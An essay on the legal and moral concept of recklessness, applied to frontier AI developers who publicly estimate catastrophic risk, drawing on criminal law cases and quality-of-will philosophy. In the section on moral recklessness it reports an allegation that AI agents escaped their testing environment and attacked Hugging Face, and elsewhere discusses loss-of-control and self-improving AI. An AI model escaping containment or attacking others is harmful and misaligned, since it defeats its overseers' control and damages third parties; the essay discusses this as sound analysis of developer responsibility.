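# Recklessness as Insufficient Regard for Others in Frontier AI Development

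## What is recklessness, in law and in morals?

Recklessness is knowingly taking a risk with other people's lives or interests without adequate justification. Critics accuse frontier developers, the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI systems, of recklessness because some of the people building these systems say that AI may kill everyone. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the developer Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026). Hubinger was speaking after a colleague, Jacob Coxon, had resigned and accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The Future of Life Institute's statement on the pursuit of AI that can build itself, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*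 (2026), uses the word "reckless" in its title.

The same companies expect AI to bring very large benefits, so whether they are being reckless depends heavily on what the word means. Lawyers have worked harder than anyone to define it, and their definitions are a useful place to start even outside a legal case.

### Four states of mind

The best-known definition of recklessness comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962. More than two-thirds of American states have adopted it in whole or in part. The Code replaced many older terms with four mental states. A person causes a result purposely if she consciously aims to cause it, and knowingly if she is aware that her conduct is practically certain to cause it. She causes it recklessly if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, and negligently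 if she should have been aware of such a risk but was not.

Suppose a driver takes a blind bend at sixty miles an hour without braking and kills a man on the pedestrian crossing just beyond it. How the killing is classified depends on what she believes and wants. She kills him purposely if she hates him, knows he crosses there at six every evening, and has timed her approach to hit him. She kills him knowingly if she only wants to catch a ferry but has seen him from higher up the hill and is practically certain he will still be in the road, even though she would be delighted if he somehow got clear. She is reckless if she remembers that people use the crossing at this hour and thinks somebody might be on it, but doesn't slow down because she wants to catch the ferry. She is negligent if she is so preoccupied with the ferry timetable that the crossing never occurs to her, although she has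 just passed a sign for it and any reasonable driver would have slowed.

The knowing driver and the reckless one differ only in how likely each thinks the death is. Purpose, by contrast, does not depend on probability. Someone who fires at an enemy from a mile away, expecting to miss, still acts with the purpose of killing.

The drafters also ranked the mental states. Under the Code, proof of a more culpable state always suffices where the law requires a less culpable one, and where a statute doesn't specify a mental state, the prosecutor has to show at least recklessness. So recklessness is ordinarily the minimum for criminal guilt, and negligence is enough only where a legislature has said so. Antill, in *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability* (2022), illustrates the ranking with homicide: a purposeful killing is murder, a reckless one is typically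 manslaughter, and a negligent one is negligent homicide. But a reckless killing counts as murder if it manifests "extreme indifference to the value of human life". That phrase concerns the killer's attitude to other people rather than how much she foresaw or how likely she thought the death was.

It should be fairly clear why critics of AI developers reach for recklessness and leave the other three alone. Hardly anyone thinks that the developers want a catastrophe. A person who puts the chance at 10% is a long way from practical certainty, so knowledge does not fit either. And negligence is the wrong word for people who talk about the danger in public. (Some theorists would redraw this map: Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan, in *The Essence of Culpability* (2009), begin with recklessness and rebuild the other states around it.)

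### Taking the definition apart

Section 2.02(2)(c) of the Model Penal Code defines recklessness in four parts: the person consciously disregards a risk, the risk is substantial, it is unjustifiable, and disregarding it is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act.

"Conscious disregard" means that the agent was aware of the risk and went ahead. The agent need not be indifferent, as the word "disregard" might suggest. A driver who thinks hard about the danger at a crossing, feels sick about it and still doesn't slow down has probably disregarded the risk in the relevant sense. The drafters' own example supports this reading. In comments of 1955, which the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* reproduces, they imagined a surgeon who performs an operation knowing that it is very likely to be fatal, but who reasonably thinks that the patient has no safer chance.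 On their account, the surgeon is not reckless because the operation has a proper purpose and there is no better option. Worrying about the risk beforehand would not have been enough. If that is right, a developer cannot answer a charge of recklessness just by showing how seriously it takes the danger, though what it does about the danger may well affect whether the remaining risk is justifiable.

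The drafters set no numerical threshold for a "substantial" risk. *The Essence of Culpability* argues that this requirement is not really independent of the next one, because a small risk taken for no good reason may be worse than a large one taken for an excellent reason.

The definition therefore depends mostly on the word "unjustifiable". The drafters listed what to consider: the nature and degree of the risk, the nature and purpose of the conduct, and the circumstances known to the person acting. As the surgeon's case shows, these factors together can make even a probable death acceptable. But the drafters acknowledged that there was no way to state the final value judgement that did not "beg the question in the last analysis", and that the jury had to evaluate the conduct and decide whether to condemn it. This hardly matters for the driver and the ferry, where any jury will know what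 to think, but it matters a great deal for AI. Someone can accept every word of the definition and still have no idea how to weigh a cure for cancer against a chance of extinction, or whether a benefit to some people can justify a danger to others.

The last part, gross deviation, keeps ordinary lapses out of the criminal courts. Driving slightly too fast on an empty road is a risk people should not take, but law-abiding people often take it. The law compares the actor with a law-abiding person "in the actor's situation". The Hawaii State Legislature, following the drafters, counts blindness or a recent blow to the head as part of that situation, but not heredity, intelligence or temperament, so someone who gambles by temperament is held to the same standard as everyone else.

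This test is hard to apply to the head of an AI company, because very few people have been in that situation and most of them face the same accusation. Showing that a company is no worse than its competitors would settle the matter only if the competitors' conduct were acceptable.

### The English version

English law reached a simpler definition in *R v G* (2003). For about twenty years before that, the courts had followed *R v Caldwell*, under which a person could be reckless for giving no thought to a risk that would have been obvious to an ordinary prudent person. So the English courts counted as recklessness some of what the American drafters called negligence. In *R v G*, two boys, aged 11 and 12, set fire to some newspapers in the yard behind a shop, threw them under a wheelie bin and left. They expected the papers to burn out on the concrete, but the fire spread to the bin and then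 to the shop, and did about £1 million of damage. As Oxford University Press' *Chapter 13 Interactive key cases* records, everyone accepted that neither boy had appreciated the risk of the fire spreading as it did, but the trial judge had directed the jury to apply the *Caldwell* test.

The House of Lords, then the highest court, rejected that test. According to the summary in the Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, the judges thought it "neither moral nor just" to convict someone, especially a child, because another person would have noticed a danger that he missed. In the law of criminal damage, which the case concerned, a defendant is now reckless about a result only if he realised that it might happen and if running the risk was unreasonable in the circumstances as he knew them.

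That leaves two questions. The first is whether the boys saw the risk, which is a fact about them. The second is whether it was reasonable to take the risk they saw, which the court decides regardless of how good the defendant thinks his reasons were. Australian federal law makes the same distinction. The Attorney-General's Department's guide to the federal Criminal Code traces the Australian concept to the American one and treats "unjustifiable" as a question of fact, to be answered in light of what the person knew.

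The English test has no counterpart to the words "substantial" and "gross". Someone aware of a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster might not count as reckless under the American definition because the chance is too small. Under the English test, the only remaining question would be whether the risk was reasonable to take. That difference could decide a case where the potential harm is as large as human extinction.

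Under both definitions, an executive who honestly thinks that talk of extinction is nonsense cannot be reckless about that risk, only negligent, because he does not see it. The charge of recklessness applies most strongly to developers who have studied the danger and admit to it. Some people will find this perverse, since it seems to reward a closed mind. They can still see merit in the judges' view in *R v G*, because a person who sees that she may kill someone and carries on has made a choice about that person's life, unlike someone who sees no risk.

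### Wrong acts and blameworthy people

In the Code, "culpability" is a label for the four mental states. In moral philosophy, and in what follows, it means how blameworthy a person is for what she did, as distinct from whether she should have done it. All four drivers above did something they should not have done, but they are not equally to blame.

The same distinction separates a justification from an excuse. If the driver has a passenger who will bleed to death unless he reaches a hospital in ten minutes, and she has good reason to think the crossing is almost certainly empty, it may be permissible for her to take the bend fast. If so, she has a justification, and she did nothing wrong even if she kills someone. If instead a gunman will shoot her if she slows down, many people would say that she still ought not to risk a stranger's life to save her own, but few would blame her as they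 blame the woman who wanted to catch her ferry. She has an excuse, which reduces or removes the blame but leaves the act wrong. The law recognises both kinds of defence. Antill lists necessity, self-defence and duress among the defences in the Code. The first two are normally justifications, while duress, the gunman's case, is usually an excuse.

Taking a risk is reckless only if the risk is unjustified, so a developer who argues that the benefits of AI outweigh the danger is denying that they were reckless. A developer who pleads an excuse has already conceded that the risk should not have been taken.

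Some common defences of AI development shift between justification and excuse. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, reports Coxon's view that Anthropic believed itself to be the only responsible AI lab and was therefore racing to get there first. As a justification, the argument is that the world is safer if a careful company leads, which needs evidence. As an excuse, it is that competition leaves a company with no real choice. That might soften the blame, but it also implies that the company ought to stop if it could, and a company would be uncomfortable saying so while it is hiring.

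### Recklessness without a crime or a victim

If the pedestrian had not been there, the reckless driver would have rounded the bend and caught her ferry without harming anyone. Her state of mind and conduct would have been the same as when the man died, so it would be strange to call her reckless in one case and careful in the other. Philosophers disagree about whether her luck in the harmless case affects how much blame she deserves, but she was reckless either way, before she knew the outcome.

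Criminal law partly reflects this. Recklessness is a state of mind about some element of an offence, not a crime on its own, and manslaughter requires that someone has died. But legislatures have also created offences that consist in creating a risk. Jury instructions from the New Jersey Courts describe one of them, recklessly creating a risk of widespread injury or damage, where "widespread" can mean serious bodily injury to five or more people. The prosecutor has to prove that the defendant created the risk, but not that anyone was hurt. The reason not to wait for the harm is even plainer with human extinction, because no one would be left to assign blame.

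Conduct can also be morally reckless when no law forbids it. A man can be reckless with a friend's secret or his sister's savings without committing a crime. A criminal conviction requires a legally defined offence and proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the lack of either tells us little about whether the conduct was decent.

The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, is the largest legal action so far over the control of frontier AI. It is a civil suit against OpenAI under unfair-competition and nuisance law, brought after agents running on the company's experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards, and that in the weeks before the attack it "ignored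 or missed signs" that its agents had escaped their testing environment. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. Ignoring a warning sign is the beginning of recklessness, whereas missing one is at most negligence. A civil suit of this kind can leave open which of the two OpenAI did, but anyone judging whether the company was morally reckless has to decide.

Most of what follows concerns the moral charge. Like the American and English legal definitions, it requires that a person was aware of the risk and lacked a good enough reason for taking it. It does not require a gross deviation, because moral blame comes in degrees and can be slight. It also raises the question of why knowingly taking an unjustified risk should reflect badly on a person, which a court does not usually need to answer.

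The Code's ranking of mental states suggests that blame depends on what a person intended or foresaw. Antill contrasts this with a view that goes back to Peter Strawson and that many philosophers now hold. Strawson observed that when somebody shoves me, my resentment depends less on how much it hurts than on what the shove reflects about his regard for me. He may have been pushing me out of danger, trying to injure me, or shoving me in "contemptuous disregard of my existence" because I was in the way. On this view, intention and foresight matter mainly as imperfect evidence of how much regard a person has for others. Antill argues that the Code's ranking will therefore often be the reverse of the moral one. A reckless driver who sees a pedestrian only as something that might make her late for her ferry may be more to blame than a man who deliberately ends his dying wife's life out of pity.

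## Do AI developers knowingly take a catastrophic risk?

Recklessness requires awareness of the danger, so the charge against AI developers depends first on what they believe. Beliefs are usually hard to prove. If a driver who killed someone says she never thought about the crossing, a jury has to infer what was in her mind from her speed and the position of the sign. There is more direct evidence of what some AI developers believe, because they have been describing their fears in public for more than a decade.

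### What the developers have said

Some of the best-known remarks about the risk of catastrophe predate the speakers' AI companies. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes several of them. The essay is on the website for If Anyone Builds It, a book which argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI in 2015, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He also said AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Elon Musk warned that AI was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons and later started an AI company. In June 2025 he said the outcome would most likely be good, but that even if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

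Neither man said when the end might come, and Altman was not yet running an AI company. His early remarks are also eleven years old, so they are weak evidence of what he believes now. But he does not seem to have been reassured. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), published in September, reported that Altman and other OpenAI leaders had said only days earlier that AI was entering a scary, uncontrollable phase.

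Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given more precise odds of a bad outcome than descriptions of what it would be. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that in 2025 he gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". He gave no timeframe, and the phrase could describe outcomes much less severe than extinction. In another interview he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at between 10 and 25%. He added that this left a 75 to 90% chance that everything would be fine.

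The clearest statements followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Coxon had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before 2030 or so, and that executives who word their press statements to sound sensible express the same fear in private. He was more restrained about the companies' conduct. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that he called their safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake.

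Coxon's account of other people's beliefs was second-hand evidence, but some of those people then confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend), gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade in reply to Coxon, adding that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He thought that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks said that extinction, or something similarly bad, could come in the next few years, and that more senior employees were generally more worried. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that another safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Lichtenberg also warns against reading much into the post's hundred million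 views, since a claim can come to seem plausible simply because people keep hearing it.

In the same week, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the board of its nonprofit parent and the board's safety committee. He wrote that if developers built superintelligence without better alignment, he expected people to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die". He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

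These figures cover different periods and outcomes, so they are easy to misread side by side. Hubinger's 10% over ten years averages about 1% a year. Christiano's 4% in the first year and 15% over three imply about 6% in each of the second and third years. His estimate is therefore several times higher per year, but it is for losing control, which people might survive. In 2023, The Independent quoted Christiano as predicting a "50/50 chance of doom". That was the chance of disaster once AI reached human level, whenever that might be, so his lower figures since then don't show that he has become less worried.

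The figures also cover AI in general, including other companies' AI, and none gives the risk of a single release. A developer could say that the danger it sees comes from its competitors. That is harder for Anthropic to say, because Hubinger, who works there, said that "we" have no plan to align a superintelligence, and he meant the company. Whether a developer adds to the total risk or reduces it is a question about justification. A developer is aware of the risk if the people building a system think that it, or one of its successors, might be the one that kills people.

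Concern extends beyond Anthropic and OpenAI. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. Signing suggests that they think development might become dangerous enough to need slowing down, though it does not commit them to a probability.

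### The nonprofits' lawsuit

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups used this public record to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit in San Francisco. They asked a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models, according to Associated Press' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* (2026). The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and describe five practices as unlawful, including building AI that improves itself and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

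Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Altman on the end of the world and his preparations for surviving it, and Amodei on his 25% figure. It also cites a Google DeepMind paper about harms that could "permanently destroy humanity" and a remark by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about ensuring people keep control of superintelligence. Another document it cites is one in which Anthropic, preparing to sell shares to the public, told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

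The plaintiffs use these statements to allege that the developers know their systems could cause a catastrophe and know of no reliable way to control them. They also use them to allege that the developers are right about this. Only the first allegation is about awareness, and the quotations support it unevenly. Zuckerberg's list of "important concerns" is a much weaker statement than an estimate of a 25% chance of disaster. The plaintiffs write that "Defendants" assign "terrifying and intolerably high odds" to devastation, which attributes to all five companies something that only some of their leaders have said.

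No court has ruled on any of this. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), from a small news site, reports that none of the defendants had filed a response by 13 November. It also reports an OpenAI spokesperson's statement that the company had paused training its most capable models after Florida asked a court to restrict it, and would resume only with additional safeguards. Recklessness requires seeing the danger and going ahead anyway, so a company that stops for this reason is not, for now, disregarding the risk from that training.

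### Do they mean it?

Critics respond to these quotations by calling talk of extinction advertising, since a product that might end the world sounds very powerful. Axios describes critics who suspect Anthropic and OpenAI of trying to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would suit established companies. The timing of Hubinger's post did not ease this suspicion, because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion.

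If the critics are right that developers don't believe their own warnings about extinction, the developers are not reckless about it, because they don't think they are risking it and so lack the awareness that recklessness requires. A company would find this defence awkward to offer, though, since it amounts to saying that its leaders frightened the public for money.

The evidence is mostly against it. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. He still holds shares in OpenAI, so he isn't entirely disinterested, but accusing both companies of irresponsibility is unlikely to promote either. If he is right that executives are more frightened in private, that is better evidence than anything they say publicly. Anthropic's warning to investors is harder to assess. A company has little reason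 to call its own product uninsurable, but lawyers drafting such documents tend to list everything that could conceivably go wrong.

The suspicion that talk of extinction is marketing has some basis. The essay from If Anyone Builds It includes a guess that around 2015 some executives found apocalyptic talk a good way to raise money from people who took the danger more seriously than the executives did. Marketing may explain why some executives talk about extinction so readily, but they could still sincerely believe in the danger.

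A more modest doubt is that the numbers may express uncertainty rather than real estimates. Axios reporters suggest that people inside an AI company can use a 10% chance of doom as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Christiano described his own percentages as a rough statement of his subjective beliefs and said he had no model that could produce precise or stable ones. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once put the chance of extinction within a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

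None of this means that developers are unaware of the risk. The English test in *R v G* is whether the defendant realised that the harm might happen, and someone who answers "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" has plainly realised it. Realising it doesn't require a model, and the driver approaching the crossing has none either. Alexander and Ferzan, the theorists who start from recklessness, go further. They hold that the risk that matters is the one the agent believes she is taking, however she arrived at the belief. *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, by Simons, quotes an example from their book in which a man drops a bowling ball from a roof to measure gravity, thinking that there are people below. His friend and the doorman estimate the danger differently, and a window washer with a better view can see that hardly anyone is there. Alexander and Ferzan call the man reckless based on his own estimate.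 Uncertainty may still affect how serious the recklessness is, because a vague sense that harm might happen is compatible with a very small chance of it.

### What if the danger isn't real?

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, thinks that the developers are sincere but wrong. He argues that Hubinger's fear is really about LLM-powered agents, which are ordinary computer programs that repeatedly prompt a large language model for the next step and carry it out. Most such agents help people write software and are not especially dangerous. Newport worries about those that developers equip with hacking tools, strip of most safety checks and leave running for days without supervision. But he thinks that the abilities of language models are too uneven and limited for these agents, on their own, to become superintelligent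 and threaten human existence.

He guesses that the companies build them anyway because of a "salvation ideology", in which superintelligent AI will either heal the world or destroy it. Even if he is right, this does not show that the companies are unaware of the risk. Someone who expects superintelligent AI to either heal or destroy the world evidently thinks it might destroy it, even if they came to that belief for bad reasons.

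Newport's technical argument is a stronger objection to the charge of recklessness. Suppose the road beyond the blind bend has been closed all day, so nobody could be on the crossing. The driver doesn't know this, thinks someone may be there and takes the bend at sixty. She can hardly be *aware* of a danger that does not exist, and under the Model Penal Code's definition a reckless person disregards a risk, which arguably means there has to be one. Alexander and Ferzan would still blame her, since she did what she believed might kill someone. That seems the better view of the moral question, because the road being closed is a matter of luck, just as an empty crossing would be.

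Hubinger is also considering a wider range of systems than Newport. Newport is talking about agents built around language models, while Hubinger's estimate covers anything developers might build in ten years, including systems that AI has helped to design. The worry that Axios reporters found inside the companies is mainly about AI improving itself and becoming much harder to predict or control. Newport's argument about the limits of one design doesn't rule that out.

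Newport still accuses the companies of disregarding public safety, and compares giving these agents hacking tools to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog. If he is right, the charge of recklessness about extinction may be weaker, at least in law, but the charge of recklessness about cyberattacks and other lesser harms remains. After the attack on Hugging Face, developers can hardly claim to be unaware of those dangers.

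### Half-believing it

The essay from If Anyone Builds It suggests that what some executives say in public may differ from what they tell themselves, and that both may differ from what they actually expect to happen. It argues that someone who really pictured his friends and their children dying would not go on to joke about great companies. It calls this a "missing mood", a phrase from the economist Bryan Caplan. On this account, the executives sincerely accept the arguments in the abstract, but the belief has little effect on them, much as most people accept that they will die.

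Alexander and Ferzan's account of ordinary offenders suggests that such a belief can be enough for recklessness. They require conscious awareness of risk, but people doing something dangerous are rarely thinking at that moment about exactly what might go wrong. So Alexander and Ferzan accept what they call "opaque" recklessness. Simons illustrates it with a driver called Red, who runs a red light with a vague sense that this is dangerous. She isn't thinking about pedestrians or other cars, though she would be if she asked herself what the danger was. Alexander and Ferzan consider her dim awareness enough, and they treat her as aware of the specific risks she would have named.

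Simons doubts that Alexander and Ferzan can stop there. His second driver, Green, looks away from a highway for a couple of seconds to change a CD. Green would also have recognised the danger if he had paused to think, but he didn't, and he seems merely negligent. Alexander and Ferzan can reply that Red consciously thought "this is dangerous" and Green did not, so only Red's choice took the danger into account. But Red may have thought only "I shouldn't do this", because running lights is against the rules, and Green may have felt a twinge of guilt as he reached for the CD. If a twinge is enough for recklessness, many negligent people turn out to be reckless, which weakens the distinction between recklessness and negligence that Alexander and Ferzan care most about.

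Simons also objects that Red deserves a heavy punishment if her unease came from a half-formed belief that she might kill a pedestrian, but a light one if it came from the thought of denting a parked car. Alexander and Ferzan would settle the matter by asking what she would honestly have said if questioned. Simons replies that there may be no fact about which belief caused her unease.

This objection is a serious problem for a theory of criminal law, but it is little help to the leaders of AI companies, some of whom have told interviewers that the danger is the end of humanity. They may not feel dread, but recklessness does not require it. A surgeon who has grown used to losing patients still knows that the next one may die. The objection has more force for an engineer who has heard colleagues discuss the odds of catastrophe, feels faintly uneasy and goes back to speeding up training. Her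 unease might be about extinction, job losses or what her family will say, so it would be rash to say that she is knowingly risking everyone's life.

### Choosing not to look

A developer might also admit to a very small chance of catastrophe and deliberately avoid learning more. Criminal lawyers call this wilful blindness. In Alexander and Ferzan's example, a courier thinks there is a 1% chance that his suitcase contains illegal drugs. He could easily open it, but he doesn't because he wants to stay in the gang and keep earning. The law may treat him as though he knew about the drugs. Alexander and Ferzan find this absurd, since a man who thinks something is 99% likely to be false does not know it.

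Simons defends the doctrine. He agrees that the courier doesn't literally know what he is carrying, but thinks the courier's reason for not looking makes him roughly as culpable as someone who is 90% sure. A courier who took the same 1% chance out of friendship for someone he admired would be much less to blame. Either way, the courier has already noticed the risk. His refusal to look affects how culpable he is, but a refusal to look cannot make a person reckless if he never suspected anything.

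The comparison with AI developers is imperfect, because the courier could have opened the suitcase, whereas no existing test will settle whether people could control a superintelligence that nobody has built. But developers can test the models they do have, let outsiders examine them, and investigate when something goes wrong. A company that skipped these checks because it feared having to delay a release would look much like the courier. Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety in this way, though he worried that the pressure to race would lead companies to skip steps in overseeing their models. A company that employs people like Hubinger to look for the danger, and lets them say publicly what they think, is not wilfully blind in any obvious sense. It has looked and gone ahead anyway, which is closer to ordinary recklessness.

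On Alexander and Ferzan's view, an executive who has never taken the warnings seriously enough to have an opinion about them is not culpable for the risk. Ingram explains in *The Good, the Bad, and the Klutzy* that they think culpability requires control. A driver who doesn't know that her tyre is faulty controls her decision to drive but not the danger from the tyre. But other theorists, including Antony Duff and Peter Westen, think that failing to notice a danger can be blameworthy when the failure comes from indifference and not from some weakness of mind or body. If they are right, an executive who ignored the warnings because he did not much care who might get hurt cannot defend himself by saying that he never saw the risk.

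## How does risking others show too little concern for them?

Philosophers who hold quality-of-will theories follow Strawson in tracing blame to a person's regard for others, and they think we expect much more of one another than wishing no harm. Their view matters for recklessness because it isn't obvious what there is to resent in the attitude of someone who wishes nobody harm. A driver who takes a blind bend at sixty, for example, has nothing against the man on the crossing. She would be glad to hear he had stayed at home, and if she kills him she may never get over it. AI developers presumably feel much the same about the human race.

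### What we expect from one another

The idea comes from a 1962 lecture, *Freedom and Resentment*, in which Strawson (1963) wanted to remind philosophers how much people care about each other's attitudes, both good and bad. If a stranger's scheme happens to make me richer, I benefit whatever he intended. But I have no reason to be grateful if he never meant to help me, especially if he regrets helping me. Strawson thought gratitude and resentment reflect a demand for "some degree of goodwill or regard". We make this demand of colleagues, lovers and strangers, though what we ask for varies with the relationship.

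A person can fail to meet this demand through indifference as well as malice. Strawson's discussion of excuses helps to show why the driver has failed. When someone hurts me, his friends may say that he didn't know, that somebody pushed him, or that it was the only way. In offering these excuses, they accept my demand for regard and try to persuade me that he met it even though he hurt me. (If they tell me instead that he is only a child, they are asking me not to make the demand of him.) The driver can't use any of these excuses, because she knew about the crossing, nobody pushed her, and she could have braked.

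One explanation of why awareness matters so much to recklessness is that knowingly putting others at risk shows too little concern for them. If a driver had not known about a crossing, she could have sped through it and still have cared a great deal about the people on it. A developer who says that a rival would otherwise build the same system is offering another of Strawson's pleas, "They left him no alternative", which works only if it is true.

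Theorists of criminal law have turned Strawson's demand into accounts of culpability. In *Who Cares What You Think?*, the legal philosopher Alex Sarch (2017) imagines someone who burns down a building for the insurance money, knowing that a person is inside. The arsonist would be just as happy with an empty building. He is at fault because he gave the person's life too little weight against the money. Sarch calls this insufficient regard, which he understands as a mistake in recognising, weighing or responding to the reasons bearing on what to do.

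Andrew Simester's version of the idea fits the risk-taker better than Peter Westen's. Simester, quoted in Sarch (2023), *Too Objective for Culpability?*, says that a culpable person "cared insufficiently about" the interests of others and so was not moved enough by them. On this view, the driver's fault is something missing from her motives, and she may care about strangers a good deal and still not care enough. Westen holds that a lawbreaker is blameworthy if he was motivated by disrespect for the interests that the law protects. Taken literally, that leaves out the driver, because she is motivated by catching the ferry.

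How much concern is enough depends on what else the person could have done. According to *You Just Didn't Care Enough*, people are blameworthy for something if it happened, instead of something better, because they cared too little. The driver is to blame for taking the bend at sixty instead of thirty, but not for driving to the ferry. Critics of AI developers should likewise name the better alternative. The complaint that a company trained a system before anyone knew how to control it, when it could have waited, is more specific than the complaint that it built the system. A company that cared enough to hire safety researchers may still not have cared enough to wait for their results.

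### Where should we look for concern?

The driver might weep at the man's funeral. Whether she cared about him after all depends on what caring is, and philosophers disagree about that.

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder think that concern for others is a kind of desire. In *In Praise of Desire* they define good will as wanting the right ends for their own sake, and conceiving of those ends in the right way. They hold that such desires not only move people to act but also commonly shape what they feel, notice and learn. If so, a person who cared about strangers would tend to feel alarm at the thought of killing them and to spot signs of danger quickly. This lends some support to the complaint in the If Anyone Builds It essay that AI executives lack the mood that fits their predictions. But desires don't always have these effects, so an executive's calm is only weak evidence that he doesn't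 care.

Others look at how a person decides. Pamela Hieronymi, whom Antill quotes, argues that when people settle what is true, what is important and what to do, they form the part of their minds that we judge when we praise or blame them. On this view, the driver decided at the bend that the ferry mattered more than the chance of killing someone, and her tears afterwards, though sincere, can't change that decision.

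David Shoemaker distinguishes the quality of a person's character, of her judgement and of her regard for others. He thinks that a different reaction suits each, and that anger is the response to poor regard. This distinction helps to separate two complaints about AI companies that critics often treat as one. An executive who estimates the odds of disaster carefully but gets them badly wrong may have shown poor judgement without showing poor regard for anyone. If quality-of-will theorists are right, recklessness is a failure of regard.

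Outsiders can often see whether a person tried less harmful alternatives, even though they can't see the person's desires or decisions directly. Antill's later article, *Reluctant Wrongdoing, Intentional Wrongdoing*, develops this idea by comparing women who deliberately kill an abusive partner with Derek Chauvin, the Minneapolis police officer who killed George Floyd by kneeling on his neck for more than nine minutes and said that he had not meant Floyd to die. Many of the women had first gone to the police, to relatives or to a shelter, and killed only when they could see no other way out. Chauvin had many safer ways to make an arrest and used none. The women had what Antill calls "avoidance commitments", a readiness to look for less harmful means and to use them even when they are more burdensome. Chauvin had no such commitments and so, on Antill's view, showed less concern for human life.

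Developers have given some evidence of this kind, but it is hard to interpret. The employees who asked the US government for tools to slow AI development wanted a safer alternative to exist, but signing the request took little sacrifice. OpenAI sacrificed more when it paused training, but Florida had already gone to court, so the pause may reflect worry about the courts more than concern for the public. It would be better evidence if a company chose a slower or more expensive method when nobody was forcing it to.

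### How much disregard does an act show?

People often have worse attitudes than their acts reveal. Sarch imagines Jack and Jill, who each use a program to skim fractions of a cent from other people's bank accounts and each end up with $500. Jack naively thinks it is a harmless prank. Jill hates everyone in her community and wants them to suffer, but she is ill and far away, so this is the worst she can do for now. If an act's culpability equals all the ill will that produced it, Jill's petty theft is extremely culpable. Sarch finds this implausible, and notes that a court would convict both of equally serious offences.

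He also rejects the suggestion that an act shows whatever a reasonable observer would infer from the evidence. Suppose Charlie is planning to murder his uncle and goes for a drive to think about it. Lost in thought, he carelessly hits a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Even if Charlie later confessed to the plan in court and everyone learned of his murderous will, his driving would still have been merely careless. Likewise, if a leaked message showed an executive sneering at the public, we would learn something about him, but on Sarch's view last year's product launch would be no more reckless.

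Sarch's alternative is the manifestation account, on which an act is culpable to the degree that it manifests disregard, even if the person who did it had more disregard than that. He measures this by the smallest departure from the correct weighing of reasons that would lead someone to do the same thing. Suppose the reasons for stealing a car deserve a weight of 1 and the reasons against it a weight of 10. The thief hates the owner, so she gives the reasons for stealing a weight of 20 and the reasons against only 2. Her errors are 19 and 8, or 27 in total. But someone could make a much smaller error and still steal the car. If weights move in steps of 0.1, they could raise the reasons for stealing from 1 to 10.1, or lower the reasons against from 10 to 0.9. Either way the error is 9.1, which is how much disregard the theft manifests.

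This method never attributes more disregard to people than they had. Suppose the correct weights of the reasons for and against an act are *p* and *c*, and the agent gives them weights *p′* and *c′*. Her total error is at least (*p′* − *p*) + (*c* − *c′*), which equals (*c* − *p*) + (*p′* − *c′*). Since she acted, *p′* was greater than *c′*, so her error is larger than *c* − *p*, the gap between the correct weights. The smallest error that could have led her to act is only slightly larger than that gap.

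The proof assumes that people do what they give most weight to. This is compatible with acting against one's better judgement, because Sarch defines weight as the pressure that a consideration exerts on a person's motives, whatever she would say about its importance. In his example, Jane feels the full force of the reasons against stealing and gives them their correct weight of 10, but she gives the reasons in favour 10.1 and, in anguish, steals. Her error is 9.1, and her theft manifests all of it despite her reluctance.

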